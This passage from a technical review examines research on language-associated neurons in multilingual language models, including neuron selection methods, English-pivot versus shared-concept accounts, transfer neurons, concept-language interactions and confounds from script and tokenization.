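The paper also tested a simpler rule from earlier work, which counts the languages in which a neuron's activation rate exceeds a threshold. For the same four groups, this rule selected 1,329 neurons, while the distribution method selected 465. Ablating the distribution method's neurons did about seven times as much damage per neuron to the languages of their group. As with single languages, the comparison used mean ablation, which favours the distribution method.

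The Chinese–Japanese group is also the largest in Aya-23-8B, with 355 neurons, and ablating it in Llama 3.1 70B again harmed both languages substantially. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, 88.1% of the Chinese neurons belong to groups. Tang and colleagues had observed that neurons in larger models tend to specialize in one language, but the result for Llama 3.1 70B suggests that this group persists even in a large model.

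Indonesian and Vietnamese share few neurons in SmolLM3, but ablating those neurons harmed both languages considerably. SmolLM3 officially supports neither language, and the paper suggests that a model with little training in a language may depend heavily on a few neurons. This explanation is a guess based on one model, and the paper did not test it by varying the training data.

The groups depend on which languages the comparison includes, as do the selections for single languages. Some of the 232 neurons might have been in larger groups if the comparison had also included Korean or Cantonese.

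### Few language-associated neurons in the middle layers

In Llama 2 70B, the neurons that LAPE selects are mostly near the first and last layers. Counting a neuron once for every language it belongs to, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 in the second of the model's 80 layers, about 100 in each layer from the 5th to the 47th, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. They also found that the similarity between the vectors of translated sentences rises quickly in the first layers, peaks, and then gradually falls, so it is high where language-associated neurons are few. They infer that the first layers bring different languages into a common representation and the last layers turn the result into words of a particular language.

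Kojima and colleagues found a similar concentration in the first and last few layers of XGLM, BLOOM and Llama 2, using a different score and a broader definition of a neuron. But the pattern has exceptions, including some in Tang and colleagues' own counts. In the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM, the first 15 of 30 layers contain only 27 of about 6,070 assignments, while the last three contain 73%. In Llama 2 7B, French has 220 neurons in the first layer, 34 in layers 3 to 12 combined and 410 in layers 23 to 28, but only 32 in the last layer.

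LAPE may exaggerate the concentration at the ends because it applies the same threshold to every layer, while activation rates vary with depth. According to *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, gate values in Llama 3.1 8B are positive 38% of the time in the first layer, about 20% in most middle layers and 48% in the last. A middle-layer neuron is therefore less likely to pass the threshold, however well it separates languages. Average precision has no such threshold, so the threshold cannot explain the whole pattern.

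The first layers may also matter more for some languages than for others. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* found far fewer neurons for Dutch and Italian than for Japanese and Korean in these layers, and suggests that Dutch and Italian text starts out closer to English and needs less conversion. Kojima and colleagues' curves for Llama 2 7B fit this idea, with many Chinese and Japanese neurons near the input and few French and Spanish ones. However, LAPE finds twice as many French neurons as Chinese ones in the first layer of the same model, so support for the explanation depends on how neurons are scored.

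Neurons are distributed differently across layers when the selection method doesn't penalize those shared between languages. In *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) took the neurons that fire most often in each language and found which ones each pair of languages had in common. In Llama 3 8B, these shared neurons were mostly in the middle and final layers. Some may fire often on any text, so the method doesn't isolate neurons specific to the two languages. The result does confirm that the middle layers have few language-associated neurons because many of their active neurons are shared between languages, not because those layers do little.

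### English as a pivot or a shared space of concepts

Researchers have two main accounts of what happens in the middle layers. In the English-pivot account, the model converts its input into English, solves the task in English and converts the answer back. Zhao and colleagues, who developed PLND, argue for this view. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) reviews the debate and adds that Zhao and colleagues found Chinese in the same role in a Chinese version of Llama. The pivot would then be whichever language dominates the training data.

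On the other account, the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no language, and the model never translates the input into English words. The layers look English because the concept space formed mostly from English text and so leans towards English.

The evidence often fits both the English-centred account and the concept account. Xu and colleagues had Llama 3 translate 60 words from French into Swahili and applied the logit lens, which converts the vectors of intermediate layers into next-token predictions as if they came from the last layer. In the middle layers, the vectors for the French words lay close to those for the correct English words. One would expect this whether the model translated French into English first or represented a concept whose nearest word happened to be English. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* cites *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler and colleagues,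 2024) in support of an English-centred space, while Martins and Dunn list it under the concept account.

Tang and colleagues tested which language lies at the centre by shifting sentence vectors from one language to another:

ĥ = h − v_k + v_c

Here h is the vector of a sentence in language k, v_k is the average vector for that language, and v_c is the average for the proposed central language c. The shifted vector was then compared with the vector of the sentence's translation in c. In Llama 2 70B, whose training data was about 90% English, similarity was clearly highest with English as the central language. In the largest BLOOM model, trained on about 34% English and 18% Chinese, similarity was high for several central languages, including English and Chinese. The central language therefore seems to depend on the mix of languages in the training data, as both accounts predict.

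A prompting result counts against the strictest version of the pivot account. When Xu and colleagues asked Llama 3 to translate words from Arabic into Hebrew, it answered 47.0% correctly. Telling it to use English as an intermediate step raised this to 64.5%. If the model already reliably translated everything into English internally, the instruction should have made little difference. The model may still use English some of the time, or use it with errors that the explicit step avoids.

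### Neurons that move text between language regions

Neither account explains which parts of the model bring languages together. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* proposes that certain feed-forward neurons do this by moving the residual stream from a region typical of one language towards a shared region, and that others move it back out before the model writes its answer. The paper calls the first group Type 1 transfer neurons and the second group Type 2.

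To find them, the paper asks how far each neuron's contribution moves the stream towards a target point:

score = average of [cos(r + αv, C) − cos(r, C)]

Here r is the residual stream just before the feed-forward block, α is the product of the neuron's two branches, v is its output vector and C is the target. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If the cosine with the target is 0.60 without the neuron's contribution and 0.61 with it, the neuron scores 0.01 on that sentence.

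The paper looks for inward neurons in layers 1 to 20 of a 32-layer model, using the average of English sentences and their translations as the target. It looks for outward neurons in layers 21 to 32, where the target is the average of sentences in the language itself. The choice of target builds in the assumption that the shared region is centred on English, so the method can't test that assumption.

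The paper tested the top 1,000 inward neurons for each language in Llama 3 8B, about 0.2% of all neurons. In the middle layers, the vectors for a sentence and its translation are normally much more similar than those for two unrelated sentences. Zeroing the inward neurons sharply reduced this difference, while zeroing 1,000 random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect. The test used different sentences from those used to find the neurons.

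Zeroing them also made the model worse at answering factual questions. The table covers questions that the model had originally answered with an F1 score above 0.5. (F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.)

| Language | Original F1 | Drop, inward neurons | Drop, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
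| Italian | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The neurons clearly matter, but the order of the languages is puzzling. Zeroing them hurt performance most in Dutch and Italian, which start closer to English and so should depend least on neurons that move text towards the English-centred region. The inward neurons for these languages may have a more general function, which would also fit their weak connection to any one language. The paper scored how well activations distinguish the target language from the others on a scale from 0 to 1, and inward neurons scored 0.16 for Japanese but only 0.03 to 0.05 for the other languages. Zeroing the same neurons while the model answers English questions would help check this explanation, since English text should need no transfer.

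Outward neurons look more like the language-associated neurons that other methods find. They concentrate in the last layer, and the top 100 scored between 0.19 for Italian and 0.40 for Japanese on the same scale. It makes sense that they are more specific to a language, because they push towards a different region for each one, while inward neurons all push towards the same region whatever language the text is in.

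The languages do not merge completely, even where they come closest. The paper ran translations of the same 1,000 questions in five languages through Llama 3 8B and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The languages formed separate clusters in the first layers, converged towards the middle and separated again at the end. Japanese and Korean remained partly apart throughout.

### Language identity in every layer

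Martins and Dunn argue that language identity remains strongly present in the middle layers too. They studied Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, and represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors. In one experiment, they took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and computed the average vector, or centroid, for each language. In layer 8, at least 98% of sentences were closest to the centroid of their own language, nearly the same as in the first and last layers. A replication with TED talks gave similar results.

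In another experiment, they trained a classifier on each layer to recognize about 200 languages, with 5,000 sentences per language. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of a language's sentences it finds with the share of its labels that are right, was 0.91 in the first layer and between 0.88 and 0.90 in every other layer. Scores varied much more between languages than between layers. Thai, the only language in the data written in the Thai script, had an almost perfect score, while Hindi stayed around 0.75 because the classifier confused it with other languages written in Devanagari.

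This seems to contradict the idea of a shared space, but an invented example shows that the two are compatible. Suppose every sentence vector is the sum of a meaning part of length 10 and a language part of length 1, and has 2,048 coordinates, as in Llama 3.2 1B. Translations have the same meaning part, and the language parts of different languages are at right angles. The cosine between a sentence and its translation is then

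100 / (100 + 1) ≈ 0.99

so the two vectors are almost identical. Unrelated sentences in one language, by contrast, have a cosine of about 0.01 if their meaning parts point in random directions. By these measures, the space is organized almost entirely by meaning.

Yet one can identify the language of nearly every sentence. Averaging the vectors of thousands of sentences in one language cancels out their meaning parts and leaves a centroid that consists of the language part. A sentence's squared distance to its own language's centroid is on average 2 less than to another language's, and random differences in meaning change this margin by only about 0.6. More than 99% of sentences would therefore be closest to their own language's centroid, although the language part accounts for only 1% of the vector's squared length.

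Martins and Dunn's centroid test shows that the vectors carry language identity, but not that language outweighs meaning, so it does not establish their claim that language remains the major factor organizing the vectors. They accept that the middle layers may also contain concepts independent of language. Their results rule out a model that erases the input language, but neither the pivot account nor the concept account requires the model to do so.

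The small number of language-associated neurons in the middle layers is also consistent with a classifier detecting language identity there. Information that the first layers add to the residual stream can persist until the last layers use it, without neurons in between computing it again. Since a classifier shows only that information is present, the middle layers may make little use of language identity.

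A third experiment shows that distances to centroids can be misleading. Martins and Dunn collected 70 sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana", and placed a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each. They conclude that the model tends to treat the ambiguous sentences as Spanish, but in layer 8, 77% of those without added context were closest to the Portuguese centroid. In the last layer, 97% of those with Portuguese context were closest to the French one. The centroids came from parliamentary speeches and the test sentences from news, so the difference in genre may have distorted the distances. The classifier, which was trained on more varied text, still recognized Portuguese in the last layer with a score of 0.95.

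### Whether similar languages share more neurons

If sharing reflects what languages have in common, related languages should share more neurons. Kojima and colleagues published overlaps for several models, which become easier to compare next to the number that chance would produce if neurons were spread evenly:

| Model | Chance | Spanish–French | Chinese–Japanese | Largest other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
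| XGLM 564M | 18 | 57 | 27 | 93 (French–Chinese) |
| XGLM 1.7B | 9 | 60 | 30 | 43 (German–Japanese) |
| XGLM 2.9B | 5 | 28 | 30 | 16 (Spanish–Chinese) |
| BLOOM 560M | 18 | 168 | 5 | 91 (English–French) |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 9 | 140 | 8 | 88 (English–French) |
| BLOOM 3B | 6 | 98 | 11 | 64 (English–Spanish) |

Spanish and French share more neurons than any other pair in all three BLOOM models, at 9 to 17 times the chance level. In the two smaller models, the overlap is 8.4% and 7.0% of each language's set, so the 5% limit in Kojima and colleagues' abstract does not hold for every model. In the smallest XGLM, three other pairs share more neurons than Spanish and French, and none of them looks like an obvious match.

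Training data seems to affect how many neurons Chinese and Japanese share. BLOOM's training data officially contained no Japanese, and its overlap between the two languages is close to chance or below it. XGLM was trained on both, and its overlap rises from 1.5 times chance in the smallest model to more than 6 times in the largest. In Llama 2 7B, Chinese and Japanese share more neurons than any other language pair. The two languages are unrelated, and researchers usually attribute this overlap to their shared characters.

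The language groups in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* don't consistently follow language families either. French and Spanish are closely related, but the group of Indonesian and Vietnamese and the group of Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese each combine languages from different families. Modern Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet, so shared characters cannot explain why it is grouped with Chinese and Japanese.

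Transfer neurons overlap far more than the neurons that Kojima and colleagues selected, because their score doesn't penalize a neuron for serving several languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* reports the overlaps in Llama 3 8B as Jaccard similarities, which correspond to these numbers of shared neurons out of 1,000:

| Pair | Inward | Outward |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch–Italian | 857 | 675 |
| Japanese–Korean | 675 | 540 |
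| Japanese–Italian | 582 | 413 |
| Japanese–Dutch | 561 | 374 |

Even if all the outward neurons were in a single layer, chance would produce only about 70 shared neurons. The ranking broadly follows how similar the languages are, and the differences are proportionally larger for outward neurons, which have to lead to different languages. Japanese shares more neurons with Korean than with Dutch or Italian. Linguists have not established that Japanese and Korean have a common ancestor, but the two have similar grammar, with verbs at the end of the sentence and particles after nouns, and many words borrowed from Chinese.

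Xu and colleagues compared neuron overlaps between 15 languages in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with the languages' family trees. Arabic shared more neurons with Hebrew, which is in the same family, than with Swahili, which is not. Strong overlaps generally matched the family trees within families, but not consistently across them. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Wang and colleagues in which similar languages in BLOOM did not share noticeably more neurons. Kojima and colleagues' counts suggest the opposite for Spanish and French in BLOOM models.

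## Neurons that encode a concept together with its language

Besides neurons for dogs and neurons for French, a model might have neurons for dogs in French. Such a neuron would activate on French text about dogs, but not on French text about houses or English text about dogs. LAPE's activation threshold would almost always exclude it, because few French tokens relate to dogs. Finding one requires a test that varies the concept and the language separately.

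### The interaction test

One can split a neuron's activation into four parts:

activation = baseline + concept effect + language effect + interaction

The interaction is whatever a particular combination of concept and language adds beyond their separate effects. Here are two invented neurons, tested on the words for "dog" and "house":

| | French "dog" | French "house" | English "dog" | English "house" |
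|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neuron B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With two concepts and two languages, the interaction is

(French dog − French house) − (English dog − English house)

For neuron A this is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, so it encodes "dog, in French". For neuron B it is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so it does not encode the combination. Neuron B starts from a baseline of 0.1 and adds 0.4 for dogs and 0.4 for French, whatever the other factor is.

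Both neurons respond most strongly to the French word for "dog", so a researcher who looked only at their top examples might give them the same label. Averages don't distinguish them either, because in both neurons the average response is 0.4 higher for "dog" than for "house" and 0.4 higher for French than for English. To tell the neurons apart, one has to compare all four cells.

The result can also depend on which value a study records. Suppose a gated neuron has a gate value of 1 on French and 0 on English, while its other branch is 0.8 for dogs and 0 for houses. The gate values differ only by language, but the product of the two branches is 0.8 for French "dog" and 0 everywhere else, so the neuron's output is nonzero only for that combination of concept and language. Multiplying two branches is an easy way for a neuron to combine a concept with a language, and a study that records only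 gate values would miss it.

A neuron that detects the written word "chien" also shows a large interaction, so a large interaction doesn't prove that the neuron represents a meaning. To rule this out, one would need to test the neuron on other French expressions for dogs, such as "toutou" (roughly "doggy"), or on a pronoun that refers to a dog.

### A German neuron and the word fragments that depend on it

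*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) describes the clearest circuit that combines a language with particular content. The circuit is in a very small model, the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of models with public training checkpoints. One neuron, number 669 in layer 3, distinguishes German from English text with an F1 score of 0.97. Fixing it at its average value on English text raised the loss on German text by more than 10%.

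Part of this damage is a direct effect of language, because the neuron's output raises the probability of common German tokens and barely affects common English ones. The rest passes through later layers, where some neurons detect frequent German sequences and predict how they continue, but only if the German neuron is active. This is an interaction because it requires both the sequence and the German context.

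To isolate it, Quirke and colleagues collected German trigrams (three-token sequences) whose prediction depended on the German neuron. They placed each trigram after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German tokens, which made the context German but incoherent. Ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on these trigrams, almost entirely through the later layers. Because the trigrams were chosen for their dependence on the neuron, this result shows how strong the effect can be rather than its typical strength.

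Unexpectedly, the model learned the German neuron and the trigrams at about the same time, early in training, and at first it predicted the trigrams equally well without the neuron. Its trigram predictions slowly came to depend on the neuron, but this hardly improved them. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the dependence reduces interference. If many rare sequences share the same neurons, requiring a German context keeps the German sequences from being activated by unrelated text. The researchers did not test this explanation.

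They also found 229 neurons that identified German well at some point in training (F1 above 0.85). Ablating most of them made no noticeable difference.

Even this example is not a neuron for "dog, in German", because its content is a string of word fragments rather than a concept. The paper also notes that the units for these sequences do not correspond to single neurons, so the combination of content and language may be spread over several neurons.

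### Changing the concept and keeping the language

If models mostly stored concepts together with their languages, it should be hard to change one without disturbing the other. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In one run, Llama 2 7B translated "book" from German into Italian. In the other, it translated "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. The most likely answer depended on the layer:

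| Layer of the copied vector | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the patch changes the language but not the concept. The model seems to determine the output language several layers before the concept reaches the last token.

To change the concept and keep the language instead, they patched the last token of the word to be translated, from a given layer onwards. This worked for every starting layer up to 15, with the model answering "book" in Chinese.

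This still leaves the possibility that the copied vector stood for "book, in German" and that the model has a separate procedure for translating German into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors for "book" over prompts with five input languages and five output languages. If the vector for concept C in language l has the form

z(C, l) = z(C) + z(l)

then averaging keeps z(C) and blends the language parts. If concepts and languages were inseparable, the average should be a useless mixture. Instead, the model became more likely to give the right Chinese word than with a vector from one language pair. Averaging also helped in the other models they tried, including Llama 3 8B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B.

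The formula is the additive model of neuron B, with vectors in place of single numbers. The experiment shows that the shared part is enough for translation, but it doesn't rule out an interaction. If each language also added its own random deviation to a concept, averaging over five languages would shrink that deviation to about 45% of its length. The improvement from averaging suggests that vectors from a single language pair contain something unhelpful. Averaging over different example prompts in the same two languages brought no gain, so the unhelpful part probably varies with language.

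Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the experiment with 398 nouns on 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model for mainly European languages. Even at early checkpoints, vectors averaged over other languages worked about as well as ordinary translation, or better, for most language pairs. But the gains did not always reflect better translation. For example, the French word "avocat" means both "attorney" and "avocado", and the patch changed the model's answer from "avocado" to "attorney", the translation that the test expected. In most other languages, the word for "attorney" does not also mean "avocado", so averaging removes the second meaning. That meaning counts as an interaction in the test because it accompanies the concept of an attorney only in French.

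The shared part was also less reliable for rare words. With French or Spanish input and English output, patching produced more errors on the least frequent concepts than ordinary translation did. The gains were largest when the output language was English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian. Körner and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each output language is aligned with the shared space. *Separating Tongue from Thought* used only simple, picturable nouns, so neither study covers words such as "Waldeinsamkeit", the German term for the feeling of being alone in the woods. Concepts tied to their language seem most likely for words like this.

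### Antonyms in three languages and in nine

Patching the residual stream replaces everything the model has computed at a token, so it can't show which units carry the concept. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines individual units in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks with a large dictionary of sparse features, to trace how the model finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

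They then changed each part of the task separately in the original model:

- Replacing antonym features with synonym features made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
- Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat made it give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- Replacing the features that track the language of the prompt changed the language of the answer and kept its meaning.

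The replacement features for the first two changes came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. The synonym features had to be six times as strong as in their original prompt, far outside their normal range, although the answer changed at about four times their original strength in all three languages.

Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were important enough to remain in the simplified circuit for every language, so the circuits overlap less than the activations do.

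Near the output, the study did find features that promote one word in one language, such as "big" in Chinese. These features matter more for French and Chinese answers than for English ones, because the multilingual features for "large" already promote the English words directly. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and also found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific decoding in later layers. The outward transfer neurons described earlier are also concentrated at the end of the model.

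A model could choose the right word without units that encode a concept together with its language. Suppose the concept of bigness adds one point each to "big" and "grand", and a French context adds one point to every French word. Then "grand" has two points, "big" and "petit" have one each, and "small" has none, so addition alone gives the right word the highest score. Translation therefore doesn't require features for a word in a particular language, and their presence in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finding about how that model works.

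Transcoder features, like SAE features, may not correspond to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the antonym study with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used 54 prompts, one for each of six words ("big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold") in each of nine languages, and estimated how much every neuron contributed to each answer. Hundreds of neurons tracked the language of the prompt, with a large peak in the final layers. Tens of neurons tracked the word or its dimension, such as temperature, mostly in the early and middle layers. No single neuron controlled the output language.

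This is the full grid that the interaction test needs, but the scoring method makes an interaction harder to find. Arora and colleagues scored neurons separately for language, word and dimension by AUROC, the probability that a random prompt from the class has a higher value than a random prompt outside it, and examined those with scores of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. A neuron that contributes only to the prompt for "hot" in French scores 0.58 for French and 0.56 for "hot", barely above the chance level of 0.5, so the cutoff excludes it. An additive neuron like B, with 0.9 for French "hot", 0.5 for other French words and for "hot" in other languages, and 0.1 elsewhere, scores 0.93 and 0.95 and is included.

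The automatic descriptions of the neurons don't reliably show which languages they respond to. One neuron in layer 25 looks like a neuron for size in Italian because its description mentions the Italian word "più" ("more"). Its score for size is 0.889, and its average contribution on the other prompts is 0.00%. If those contributions are all zero, the score implies that the neuron contributes to 14 of the 18 prompts about size, and so in at least seven of the nine languages.

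### Facts, social biases and cultures

Studies of factual recall have also found evidence of neurons that serve many languages. A knowledge neuron contributes strongly to a model's answer to a factual question. Researchers usually find such neurons with integrated gradients, which raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps and adds up the effect on the probability of the right answer. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) used a multilingual version of this method to find neurons that store a fact independently of language. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) showed that a single edit to such neurons can change a fact in all the languages tested, and that amplifying them improves predictions in languages with little training data.

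However, these methods search for shared neurons, so they don't show how much of a fact's storage is shared. For instance, *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024) selects factual neurons for each language and keeps only those selected for every language. This step would discard a neuron that stores a fact only in its Chinese form.

*Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) found a more mixed picture in multilingual BERT. It compared the 50 most active neurons for the same fact in different languages. Some facts had similar neurons across languages, while others had separate ones. (The paper calls the separate ones "language-independent", the opposite of what the term means in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*.)

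*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) concludes that how much a model shares concepts between English and Mandarin depends heavily on its training. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) suggests that one reason models share concepts across languages is that their capacity is too limited to represent everything separately for each language.

Social biases seem to be more closely tied to language. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) selected neurons for bias in four languages and three models, and found overlaps of 6.6% to 30.6% between languages. Grouping the data by type of bias instead gave overlaps of 11.4% to 80.8%. The paper infers that models represent biases differently in different languages. The overlap between languages could also be low because some selected neurons respond to the language of the text and not to the bias. A neuron like B could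 be selected for French but not for English without encoding any French form of bias.

In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) tried to separate culture neurons from language neurons. They first used LAPE to identify language neurons from Wikipedia text in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They then applied the same formula to texts from the six corresponding cultures, including proverbs, survey statements about values, and literature. They removed each language's neurons from those of the corresponding culture and called the rest "pure" culture neurons. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure.

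In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing only the pure culture neurons affected perplexity about 76% as much as zeroing all the culture neurons. The damage was mostly confined to the target culture, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Namazifard and Galke conclude that models store much of their cultural knowledge in neurons that are largely independent of language.

The design can't support that conclusion because the texts about each culture are in that culture's language. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.9 on Danish texts about Danish culture and 0.1 on Persian texts about Persian culture. The difference could come from the culture, the language or the combination. Subtracting the LAPE neurons removes only those that pass a strict cutoff, so a neuron that responds to Danish but falls just below the cutoff still counts as pure. Style also differs, since proverbs and survey statements don't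 read like Wikipedia. Adding Persian texts about Danish culture and Danish texts about Persian culture would supply the missing combinations.

### What would settle the question for one neuron

A convincing test needs every concept in every language, as in the antonym study, but with several wordings of each combination. With only one prompt per combination, one can't tell an interaction between concept and language from a quirk of that prompt. Without an interaction, the neuron's predicted activation for a combination is its average for the concept plus its average for the language minus its overall average. If the neuron encodes "dog, in French", its activation should exceed this prediction for French texts about dogs, including texts not used to select it. The check on new texts is essential because Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so even if none had a real interaction, around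 459 would pass a test with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) comes close to this design, though it studies directions in a model's activations rather than single neurons. It uses mathematics problems in eleven languages and subtracts from each version the average over all its translations. This removes the baseline and what the translations share, leaving the language effect and the interaction. The paper also tests a simpler method that uses only the average vector of each language, which captures the language effect alone and can vary in at most ten directions. If language shifted every problem in the same way, the differences between translations would stay within those ten directions, so any consistent variation beyond them would have to come from an interaction.

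The paper uses the term "language-associated variation" rather than attributing the variation to language alone, because translation also changes the wording and tokenization and may change how the model represents the mathematics. Similarly, a neuron's interaction between French and the concept "dog" could reflect the spelling of "chien" or how the tokenizer splits it.

Finally, one would have to ablate the neuron. If it encodes "dog, in French", the model should get worse at predicting "chien" in French contexts, but not comparably worse at predicting "maison" in French or "dog" and "house" in English. Ablating an additive neuron like B should also harm "maison" and "dog", if the later layers use both of its signals. The test has to cover all four words, because ablating either kind of neuron should make the model worse at predicting "chien".

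## Script, tokenization and word frequency as rival explanations

A neuron that is active almost only on Hindi text may not be responding to Hindi as a language. Hindi text also differs from English or French text in its characters, its tokens, and how often those tokens occurred in training. LAPE measures only how often a neuron is active on each language's text, so any of these differences can produce a low score.

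### How a neuron can pass for a Hindi neuron

Suppose a neuron responds to Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and is active on 70% of Hindi tokens but only 2% of the tokens in six languages with other scripts. Its LAPE score is 0.68, so it looks like a Hindi neuron. It would be just as active on Marathi, a different language that uses the same script. If Marathi replaced one of the six languages, the score would rise to 1.00 and the neuron would be assigned to both Hindi and Marathi.

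A neuron could also respond to token fragments. Computers usually store a Devanagari character as three bytes. The first is always the same, and the second has only two possible values. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Llama 3 tokenizer splits Devanagari into byte-level pieces. A neuron that detects the usual opening bytes could therefore be active on a large share of Hindi tokens, whatever words they spell.

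The neuron might instead respond to rare tokens in any language. Suppose it is active on 80% of rare tokens and 1% of common ones. If 90% of the tokens in Hindi text are rare in the training data, compared with 2% in each of six other languages, the neuron is active on about 72% of Hindi tokens and 2.6% of tokens in the other languages, which gives it a score of 0.78.

Published sets of language neurons contain hints that script, tokenization and word frequency all play a part. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov and colleagues selected neurons for 21 languages and found noticeably more for those with non-Latin scripts than for those with the Latin script. But Namazifard and Galke found more neurons for Danish than for English, so script can't be the whole explanation. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* reports a surprising overlap between Quechua, Haitian Creole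 and Swahili. The three languages are unrelated, but all use the Latin alphabet and are scarce in training data, so they may share neurons for rare tokens or short fragments. Arora and colleagues list language neurons whose automatic descriptions mention patterns in strings of characters, such as Arabic prefixes or Greek tokens with certain vowel combinations.

### Selecting neurons for the same sentences in two scripts

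Romanization, or writing a language in Latin letters, changes a text's script but not its words. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) applied it to FLORES+, a collection of the same sentences in many languages. They used Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, English and Spanish, and converted the non-Latin texts with the standard ICU software library. They made one romanized version with diacritics, such as the line over ā, and one without.

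They then ran LAPE separately on the native texts and on each romanized version, using the 2B and 9B sizes of Gemma 2 and two Llama models, 3.2 1B and 3 8B. They did the same with SAE features, keeping only those active in at least 98% of a language's sentences and on at least 10% of its tokens. If the selected units represented Hindi itself, the Hindi set should have stayed much the same across the native and romanized texts.

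The sets of units associated with a language's native script and with its romanized form typically had a Jaccard similarity below 0.3, for both neurons and SAE features. Even the two romanized versions of a language overlapped little with each other, and overlap between romanized languages and English was close to zero. In Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity between native and romanized sets peaked at about 0.3 near the ninth of 16 layers for neurons, but stayed low in all layers for SAE features. Verma and colleagues conclude that language-associated units mainly encode surface form, and that romanized text activates a third set of units, separate from those for native script and for English.

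### What the low overlap leaves open

Jaccard similarity makes the overlap look smaller than it is. If two sets of equal size have a similarity of 0.3, they share 46% of their members. LAPE selects about 1,300 of the 131,072 neurons in Llama 3.2 1B, and two random sets of that size would have a similarity of only 0.005. The average for native and romanized text in this model was about 0.11, so the two selections are related, although most of their neurons differ.

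The comparison also lacks a baseline from a single script. Two sets of Hindi neurons selected from different samples of Devanagari sentences would not be identical either, and their overlap is needed to judge how low 0.11 is.

A related problem is that the procedure romanizes all the non-Latin languages at once. LAPE compares languages with one another, so a Hindi neuron's score can change because the Russian or Urdu text has changed. The English results confirm this, since some neurons count as English only when the other languages are in their native scripts, even though the English text is identical in both conditions.

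This weakens the finding about English in particular. Suppose romanization made all the other languages activate the neurons that English activates. A neuron active on 60% of the tokens in each of the 11 languages would have the maximum score, 2.40, and LAPE would discard it. The measured overlap with English would be close to zero even though romanized text had become much more like English inside the model.

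ICU's output also differs from what people type. ICU converts text letter by letter, so it turns the Hindi word for "time" into "samaya", where people usually write "samay". It gives Chinese characters their Mandarin readings, so Japanese words written with them can come out as Chinese syllables. People's own spelling also varies, and *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025) describes romanized Urdu as inconsistent and without a standard. A model may therefore have seen little text like ICU's. Romanization changes the script, the fragments and the token frequencies together.

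Verma and colleagues answer that tokenization can't be the only cause, because the overlap remains low far beyond the first layers. But the residual stream can carry information about the input tokens through the whole model, and the last layers have to predict tokens in the right script. If both the first and last layers depend on tokens, we would expect the overlap to rise slightly in the middle layers.

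They also used a database of language properties to test whether a neuron's average activation predicts a language's family, syntax or sound system. Neurons selected in both scripts gave the best predictions in all the model settings they tried. This suggests that the minority of neurons still selected after romanization encode more than script. The evidence is weak, though, because dividing eleven languages into five groups leaves only two or three in each.

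### Shuffling the words

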